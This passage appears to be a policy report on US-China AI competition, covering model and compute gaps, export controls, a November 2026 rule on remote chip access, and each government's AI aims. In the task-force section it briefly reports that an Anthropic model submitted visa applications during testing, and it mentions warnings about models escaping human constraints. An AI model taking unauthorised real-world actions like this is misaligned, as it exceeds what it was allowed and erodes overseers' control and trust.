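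Epoch AI's own figures have the same problem. The four-month lag of open-weight models corresponds to 8 points on the index, but Epoch AI also found that the best models had been gaining 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, 8 points would take nearly seven months. Progress may also have sped up, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, a gain of about 19 points a year.

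Percentage gaps become misleading when benchmarks saturate, which happens when the best models get nearly everything right. If an American model scores 97% on a test and a Chinese one 94%, the gap is about 3%, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. A company that wants AI to work for days without supervision will care about the mistakes. So a record-low percentage gap could be partly due to the tests becoming too easy.

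Distillation also narrows measured gaps. A model trained on a rival's answers should do well on the kinds of question its makers asked the rival, and may do worse on unfamiliar work. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models' performance. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese companies achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They single out distillation because its influence is plausibly large and American companies could do more to stop it.

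All of these estimates also leave out models that outsiders can't test. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and the models that found weaknesses in internet cryptography were also unreleased. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but a company that is behind and trying to win users has good reason to release its best models quickly. So the true gap is probably wider than the gap between public models. If an American company keeps each model to itself for four months, and Chinese models trail the released versions by five, the Chinese models are nine months behind the best American ones.

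### Computing power and chips

Researchers who study compute count physical things, but they have to rely on indirect evidence. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines the site's cooling equipment in satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units indicate how much power the buildings can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour and moving fans suggested that some were running, and Cottier and Bye concluded that three were.

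They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer that those buildings contained about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. Horinger therefore has roughly 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put 90% confidence in a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They think only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

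The largest site matters for training a single model, but a country can also spread its chips across many sites. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap looks smaller when measured by data-centre capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 in China, but this includes data centres of every kind, many of which have no AI chips. The paper also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

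Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, a roughly 25-fold difference (Somala and Bye 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

Bogaart and colleagues found that the amount of AI computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to close each gap at that growth rate if the US figure stayed the same.

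| What is compared | United States to China | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all data centres | 2.3 to 1 | not comparable |
| AI computing power received since 2022 | 7 to 1 | about 2 years |
| Largest AI data centre | 14 to 1 | nearly 3 years |
| Output of AI chips in 2026 (Nvidia and Huawei) | 25 to 1 | about 3½ years |

The last row compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells all over the world, and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker.

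China is therefore years behind in computing power but only months behind in models. One explanation is that compute matters less than Americans tend to think, because Chinese engineers have found ways to manage with less. Another is that distillation and rented American chips hide the effect of the shortage. Following is also generally cheaper than leading, since the follower knows what works. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that America's real advantage was its total supply of chips. China did not quite catch up, according to Epoch AI's index. The argument about chip supply still looks sound, because the number of chips determines how many copies of a model a country can run.

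### Why Huawei cannot easily catch up

Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Export controls prevent Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

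The tighter limit for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower ordinary memory. Another 430,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and that supply should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as it could get at home, it would make only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

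These comparisons understate China's position for some kinds of work. When a chatbot writes an answer, memory speed often matters more than processor speed, and Huawei's chips may offer about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that its newest Atlas systems link 15,488 chips. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its customers probably get less out of each chip than the specifications suggest.

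### Electricity, investment and adoption

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. In *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, Yew and Wen (2026) describe an "electron gap" in China's favour and argue that the country's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the American lead.

A company with plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but power doesn't help if the company can't buy or make enough chips. Electricity would decide the competition only if American companies had more chips than they could power and China had enough chips to use its surplus electricity. If Epoch AI is right about memory, China is a long way from having that many chips.

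*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that China plans to spend $532 billion over five years to build up its AI computing capacity, or about $106 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing was $33.8 billion in one quarter of 2025, or about $135 billion at an annual rate. China's planned annual spending is therefore less than customers worldwide were already paying Nvidia for AI hardware. Construction and labour are cheaper in China, which narrows the difference somewhat.

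Adoption is the hardest to compare, although it matters most under Ding's theory that a technology benefits the country that spreads it most widely. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, equal to about a quarter of China's population. That figure is weak evidence of whether factories and hospitals are using AI productively. No published measure appears to count AI use by American and Chinese firms on the same basis. Claims that China is ahead or behind in adoption rest mostly on plans and examples.

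### Export controls from 2022 to early 2026

The United States has tried to widen its lead by denying China chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the purpose was always to slow China's progress in advanced AI and that restricting semiconductors was only the means. If so, the policy is better judged by how much AI China has been able to build than by how many chips have entered the country.

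The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, issued the first major controls on chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower chips for the Chinese market that stayed just under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed an even weaker one, the H20.

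In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls again and extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which has since become Huawei's main bottleneck. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and to export the trained parameters of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

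The US government also reversed its policy on the H20, stopping sales in April 2025 and saying in July that it would allow them. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July. That was mostly because of the American ban, so it is poor evidence that Chinese companies didn't want the chip.

The biggest loosening came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take a share of the revenue (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Officials would now judge each licence application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. BIS set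 limits on processing power and memory speed that the H200 meets and Nvidia's newer chips do not.

By mid-2026 policy was tightening again. On 31 May BIS (2026) told exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) explains that the requirement dated from 2023 and that data centres could keep using unlicensed chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise.

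### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The controls left a large gap because Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent them. BIS took the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Nobody knows how much China rented. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found that cloud companies don't publish the figure and, as far as its author knew, don't report it to the US government either.

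In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. BIS (2026) announced that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and called the AI chips it covers "super intelligence (SI) chips".

The first of the rule's two main parts covers data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced American chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule. The licence requirement depends on the customer's home country, although some news reports described it as applying to data centres located in the embargoed countries.

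"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H200s, less than 1% of the computing power at Horinger. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if their operators link them to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts of computing power from many separate data centres. That would be enough to answer users' questions but hardly enough to train a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of closely connected chips. The rule also exempts recommendation systems like those online shops use.

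The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

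Early news reports differed on when this would take effect. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, wrote on 16 November that it had already taken effect. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get licences. Morrison Foerster, citing the rule's sections, gives the following timetable.

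| Part of the rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Licences for chips going to large data centres that serve Chinese and other embargoed customers | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for data centres that were already serving such customers | Within 90 days, so by 17 February 2027 |
| Licences for the five added countries | From 19 November 2026 |
| Relief for qualifying shipments already on their way | 30 days |
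| Public comments on the rule | Until 19 January 2027 |

The 90 days therefore apply to existing data centres, not to new sales in general. The rule also formally abolished most of the Biden administration's worldwide framework, including its control on exporting model weights. The United States now regulates the rental of a few hundred chips to a Chinese company more tightly than the export of a finished model.

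### Megaspeed

Many American politicians connected the new rule with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China, which was illegal without a licence. On BIS's long-standing view, renting chips to Chinese customers from Malaysia was generally legal before November 2026, although the new rule puts the legal status of some past arrangements in dispute.

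According to Tang, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere, and Malaysia is looking into whether anyone re-exported chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China.

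None of the three governments had announced a finding of diversion by mid-November. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but his resignation is not evidence of where any chips went. The $12 billion is the reported value of the deals, not an estimate of smuggling.

There is separate evidence of large-scale smuggling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. If all were Nvidia B300s at about $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, with more than twice the computing power of Horinger. The real number is probably lower, because smugglers charge extra and often move whole servers. Trade data also can't show who was responsible.

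### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from chip manufacturing, where it is clear how they limit production. SMIC can't get the machines it needs to print smaller transistors, and Huawei can't get enough memory. Shilov reports that Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home.

Chinese AI companies have complained of shortages too. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were lowering expectations that they would overtake America. These statements deserve some weight, but executives whose companies are behind have an obvious reason to blame a lack of chips.

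By late November 2026 some commentators thought the controls were having more effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine, as Washington and American companies acted against smuggling, rented chips and distillation at the same time. The nine-month figure is better understood as a forecast. It was too early to credit the new rule with any widening of the gap, because the rule had been in force for ten days and existing data centres had until February to comply. If the gap had already widened by late November, earlier restrictions and strong new American models are likelier causes.

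The opposing argument is that the controls have helped Huawei by giving it a captive market. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to Hart, DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of them at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, which would have about as much computing power as Horinger has now. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Hart also reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when a licence is available, which, if true, means the H200 decision came too late to win them back.

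Substitution is almost certainly happening, but it has not gone as far as these examples suggest. Running a finished model is easier than training one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a very large model on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Many of Huawei's own chips also contain foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025 used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

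Low Chinese demand for the H200 could mean that companies don't want the chip, or that Beijing is trying to support Huawei by discouraging them from buying it. China was trying to build its own chip industry years before the American controls of October 2022, so the controls can't be the only cause of its progress.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030, and that Huawei's main hope of catching up, stacking circuits vertically, will not reach its AI chips before then. On these estimates, the controls benefit America mostly in this decade, while the costs of spurring a stronger Chinese chip industry come mostly in the next. This timing gives someone who expects AGI by 2030 good reason to favour the controls, but someone who expects it in 2045 should worry much more about having created a competitor.

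### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many chips China would have had without them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies would buy that many and that Beijing would let them. They have been able to apply since January, but appear to have ordered few.

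Comparing China before and after the controls is also a poor way to measure their effect. Epoch AI's estimates of the gap begin in 2023, after the first controls. ChatGPT came out weeks after those controls, so spending on AI would have changed greatly without them. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips, which delayed the effect. The policy kept changing too. Within about 20 months, Washington banned the H20, allowed it again, allowed the H200 and later restricted rentals.

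The evidence indicates that chip controls have left China with considerably less computing power than it would otherwise have. How much this has slowed its models is uncertain, and rented chips and distillation have probably reduced the effect. China has received only 10% of the world's AI computing power, but American companies would probably have outspent Chinese ones even without the controls. China might also have caught up or taken the lead without them, so a gap of only a few months between the two countries' models doesn't prove that the controls failed.

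### Whether the leader today would reach AGI first

If AGI comes within a few years from methods like today's, an American company will probably build it first. The United States has the best models and most of the chips, and its companies have stronger models that they haven't released. The chip lead could matter more as AI does more of the research. Seven times as much computing power could run about seven times as many AI systems doing research, or as many experiments, though each additional one would add less.

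A lead of four to seven months is still not very secure. It has varied between four and 14 months since 2023, so ordinary ups and downs are as large as the lead itself. A theft could eliminate it. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as many of China's policy advisers believe, current benchmarks are a poor guide to who will have it. More chips would help American researchers test ideas, but China also has many capable researchers.

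If an American company built AGI first, a Chinese company might follow within a year on current figures, provided it could still learn from American models. If the Americans kept their AGI private and the chip controls held, the Chinese company might take much longer, and its AGI would then have far fewer chips to run on.

For anyone who wants the leader to slow down for safety, tilmanr and Schaeffer think the more important question is how large the gap would be if American companies did so. If half of China's progress came from American models and chips, and a pause cut off that half, a two-month pause would shrink the American lead by only one month, rather than the two usually assumed. China might gain nearly two months at first, because its companies could keep learning from the models already on sale. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of China's progress that depends on American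 models and chips, so nobody knows how long the United States could pause and stay ahead.

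## Official documents and conduct of the two governments

If AGI comes soon, an American company will probably build it first, but that doesn't mean the American government is trying to build it. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly committed to reaching AGI by any date, so analysts have to infer each government's aims from its documents, speeches and behaviour. They have drawn nearly opposite conclusions about China's aims from much the same material.

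### How to read official texts

In China, the most authoritative texts come from Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the two dozen or so leaders at the top of the Communist Party. Texts from the Party's Central Committee and the State Council rank next, followed by those from ministries and local governments. Local officials repeat slogans from above, partly to win money and promotion, so a province's plan for AGI is weak evidence of what the national leadership wants. Articles in Party journals guide officials' thinking but are not orders.

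American texts are hard to interpret for a different reason. The president, who has the most power, is often the least careful speaker. A president's remark to reporters is not binding. An executive order binds federal agencies, but the next president can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Only Congress can pass a law or approve spending.

Spending is a useful check on both governments' claims about AGI, since a state that doesn't fund a stated priority probably doesn't treat it as one. By this measure, American companies are pursuing AGI most seriously, because they openly spend far more on it than either government does.

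What a document emphasizes also depends on its intended audience. A paper in English for foreign diplomats will stress cooperation, while instructions to provincial officials will stress growth and self-reliance. Both may be sincere, but someone who reads only one will get a one-sided view.

### What Washington is trying to win

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a race for global dominance in AI, in which the country with the largest AI industry sets the world's standards. It proposes building data centres faster, loosening regulation, increasing exports and enforcing chip controls more strictly. It does not list reaching AGI among its goals.

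The American plan discusses China, although Graylin writes that neither that plan nor the one China published the same month mentions the other country. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note in The Wire China that the American plan objects to political censorship in Chinese models and to Chinese companies' influence over standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

The closest thing to a government crash programme for AGI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. It gives researchers access to the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data so that they can use AI to make discoveries faster. The mission could help with AGI, but its purpose is to use AI in science, and private companies still build the frontier models.

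Trump made his best-known statement on the subject at a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September 2026. The day before, Dario Amodei had said the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had publicly agreed. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that when journalists asked Trump about this, he answered that America was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He said guardrails were possible but named none, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings.

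Trump didn't explain what winning would mean. Delaying a few months for safety work would do little harm if the goal is to sell more chips and software than China does, but it might make the US lose if the goal is to reach AGI first and a short lead is decisive.

Trump's conduct has been more cautious than that remark. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) dates the change to June, when an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum came out within days of each other. On 29 September, about two weeks after the trip to Ireland, Trump and six technology leaders signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX. The accord provides for internal and external reviews and leaves room for later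 regulation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that Trump announced on 4 October. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America in the lead and to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations.

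The task force's wider membership includes the defense secretary and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The Force's first action concerned an Anthropic model and was unrelated to China. The model had submitted visa applications while undergoing tests, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force's leaders then warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

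The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That started the 120 days, which end around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three dangers: cyberattacks, biological threats, and failures to control AI models. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The Force did not discuss any new laws or regulations at the meeting.

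On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines for the promises they had made in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that by then they must also publish a process for stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Independent board committees must meet by the end of January to review compliance. The accord is still voluntary, and nobody has explained what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

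The Force supervises companies that are pursuing AGI for their own reasons, and so far it has done so lightly enough not to slow them much. A government building AGI itself would behave differently. The Force's leaders could reasonably call this approach safety policy, but a Chinese official could reasonably see it as the government helping its companies race.

Washington's chip policy is better evidence of what it believes than its official documents. In December 2025, Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government would not have done if it were convinced that a few months' lead in AGI would decide who dominates the world. The decision makes much more sense if the aim was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is how supporters defended the sales. But Washington may now be taking the contest over frontier models more seriously than it did a year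 ago, given the November 2026 rule on remote access.

### Two readings of Beijing

On one reading, Beijing wants to spread AI through the economy and doesn't treat AGI as its guiding aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took this view in 2025, and CNAS took a milder version of it in 2026. Graylin, who wrote for the Asia Society after 35 years in the technology business in China, compares the competition to a stag hunt in which America chases the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China catches hares by putting AI to work in factories, hospitals and schools.

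The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025) takes the opposite view. It traces an interest in general intelligence back to the State Council's 2017 AI plan. In 2018 Xi told scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI. Local governments then began promoting AGI. Beijing's city government backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, and in 2023 called for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Shanghai started its own AGI programme in April 2025. According to the article, the State Council's AI+ policy of August 2025 completed the process by making AGI part of national planning.

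The article's best point is that adoption and AGI are compatible goals. A company that sells AI to factories earns money and experience that it can use to build better models, much as in Sytsma's economic model. Evidence that China cares a great deal about adoption therefore doesn't show that it is indifferent to AGI.

The main weakness of the Jamestown Foundation's article is translation. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. In June 2025 China's industry ministry told its officials to plan for both "general large models" and "industry-specific large models". The article treats this instruction as evidence that AGI had become part of industrial strategy, but the contrast suggests that "general" meant "not made for one industry". The article also cites contests in Inner Mongolia and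 Anhui that had "General Artificial Intelligence" in their names and offered prizes for practical applications. The Beijing institute is a much better example of work on AGI, because it is trying to build agents with the core mental abilities of people.

Texts from the top of the political system matter more. The table gives the wording most directly relevant to AGI from five of them, with the ambiguous Chinese term translated as "general AI".

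| Text | Issued by | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, July 2017 | State Council | Includes mathematical models of general AI in a long list of research topics |
| Account of a meeting, April 2023 | Politburo | Calls for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks |
| Account of a study session, April 2025 | Politburo, addressed by Xi | Calls for China to get ahead in AI and to stress applications |
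| AI+ policy, August 2025 | State Council | Aims for more than 70% use of intelligent devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030 |
| Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, October 2025 | Central Committee | Calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications |

The 2023 Politburo meeting is the best evidence for the Jamestown article's reading, though the article doesn't cite it. The meeting took place five months after ChatGPT appeared, so the leaders may have had similar systems in mind. The three later texts all emphasise applications. None of the passages the article quotes from the AI+ policy contains the Chinese term for AGI, and the policy's numerical targets measure AI use.

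A Jamestown Foundation article translates Xi's April 2025 speech as urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity". The Chinese phrase is closer in meaning to getting in early, and has no word for "decisive". The speech's official headline called for self-reliance and an "application orientation", which the article leaves out. But Xi also asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software under China's own control, neither of which China would need if it were content to apply other countries' inventions.

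Beijing's handling of chip imports suggests that it isn't sprinting toward AGI. Graylin reports that after Washington allowed sales of the H200, the Chinese government made its companies get approval before buying any. In the spring of 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, indicated that none had been sold. A government trying to reach AGI within two or three years would have wanted as many as it could get. Beijing seems to have preferred to protect the market for Chinese chips, which makes sense for a state that expects a long contest. It might still want to reach AGI eventually, using hardware that Washington can't cut off.

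The head of Alibaba has called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation takes this as a sign of what the Party-state believes, but according to Graylin, Chinese companies put far more effort into competing with one another than into carrying out a national plan. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks important national interests are at stake, and the state has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. A national AGI project could therefore start quickly, using companies that already want to build AGI.

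### Beijing's warnings in November 2026

Two official statements from November 2026 suggest that Beijing is becoming more worried about advanced AI. On 3 November China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The announcement is somewhat weaker evidence of growing worry than it appears, because the State Council had already been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, as Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China.

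*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

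Officials across China read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas are acceptable, so with this essay in print they can discuss an intelligence explosion without sounding eccentric. The essay is not a policy and contains no order to slow down, but it weakens the argument, which was fair in 2025, that influential people in China don't take the prospect seriously.

It is unclear what Chinese leaders would do if they came to share the essay's view. They might press for an agreement, since two governments that both fear losing control have something to negotiate about. Or they might decide that the technology is too important to leave to the Americans. The essay's focus on global governance fits the first possibility better, but it also supports China's long-standing claim to a larger role in writing the rules. The Chinese government would also publish much the same warning if it wanted to slow the United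 States down while China caught up.

### What each government offers other countries

Most governments will never build a frontier model, and both Washington and Beijing want them as customers and supporters. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the programme, groups of companies assemble packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. Buyers get some of the world's best technology but depend on American companies and export rules to keep it running.

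Dependence on American technology has become harder to overlook since the November 2026 rule singled out Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries for chip licences. The US government wants these countries to build on American technology but doesn't fully trust them with it. An Indonesian minister might conclude that an American AI system is risky to rely on.

China's main offer is its open-weight models. Graylin counts more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and more than 180,000 models derived from them. Because many of these models are small, a ministry can run one on its own machines and keep its data at home. But Beijing did not design this strategy. Alibaba gave away Qwen to win customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its work.

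Companies that chose openness for business reasons can abandon it. Alibaba is debating whether free models cost it too much revenue. According to a December 2026 headline in The News International, DeepSeek was setting limits on its open-source models as fears about AI safety grew. If a Chinese company came close to AGI, it would have strong commercial reasons to keep its technology private, and Beijing would probably have security reasons to want the same. Countries that relied on free Chinese models could then lose access to the best ones.

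In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in that city. The plan calls for common technical standards and for help with infrastructure and training in poorer countries. Xi promoted the proposed organisation again at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think China's interest in cooperating on AI risks is real. An organisation based in Shanghai would also give China more influence over the rules than it has in US-led groups.

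Other countries can use both American and Chinese technology instead of choosing one side. Most Chinese models still run on Nvidia chips, so a government can download Qwen and run it on American hardware. Both Washington and Beijing could count that country as a success. AGI might end this arrangement if one state had it and offered it only through its own data centres, because that state could threaten to cut off any country that displeased it.

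### The argument about values

Many Americans fear that Chinese AI would spread Chinese political values. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) identifies three ideas of how this might happen, each of which calls for a different policy.

The first is breakaway dominance, in which one country gets so far ahead that its values spread along with its power, as British institutions did during the industrial revolution. A government that expects this needs only to move fast. Drexel thinks a lead of that size is unlikely, because Chinese companies are only months behind American ones.

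The second idea is that technology has values built into it. Chinese regulations require AI systems to uphold "core socialist values", and China exports its surveillance systems through "smart city" projects. America has no comparable plan for putting AI to democratic use. Drexel argues that American companies may already be weakening democracy through deepfakes and targeted political manipulation, and that some have helped build China's surveillance state.

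Drexel's own example of the internet shows that a technology may not keep its designers' values. American engineers designed it to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool of censorship. The reverse can also happen. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Beijing censors, and released the new version for free. Most users will never retrain a model, so the original settings still matter. But Chinese values are probably easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a city's network of Chinese surveillance cameras.

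Under the third model, rivals gradually build shared rules for a dangerous technology, and the country that drafts them gains an advantage. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, made America look responsible, and drew the Soviet Union into an expensive competition to build reactors abroad. Drexel thinks the US government neglects this kind of diplomacy, and wants a presidential council or a congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

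Chinese officials, by contrast, describe the moral problem as American dominance. A February 2023 Foreign Ministry paper accused the United States of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. That October, China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI, and condemned "technological monopolies". Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai in 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

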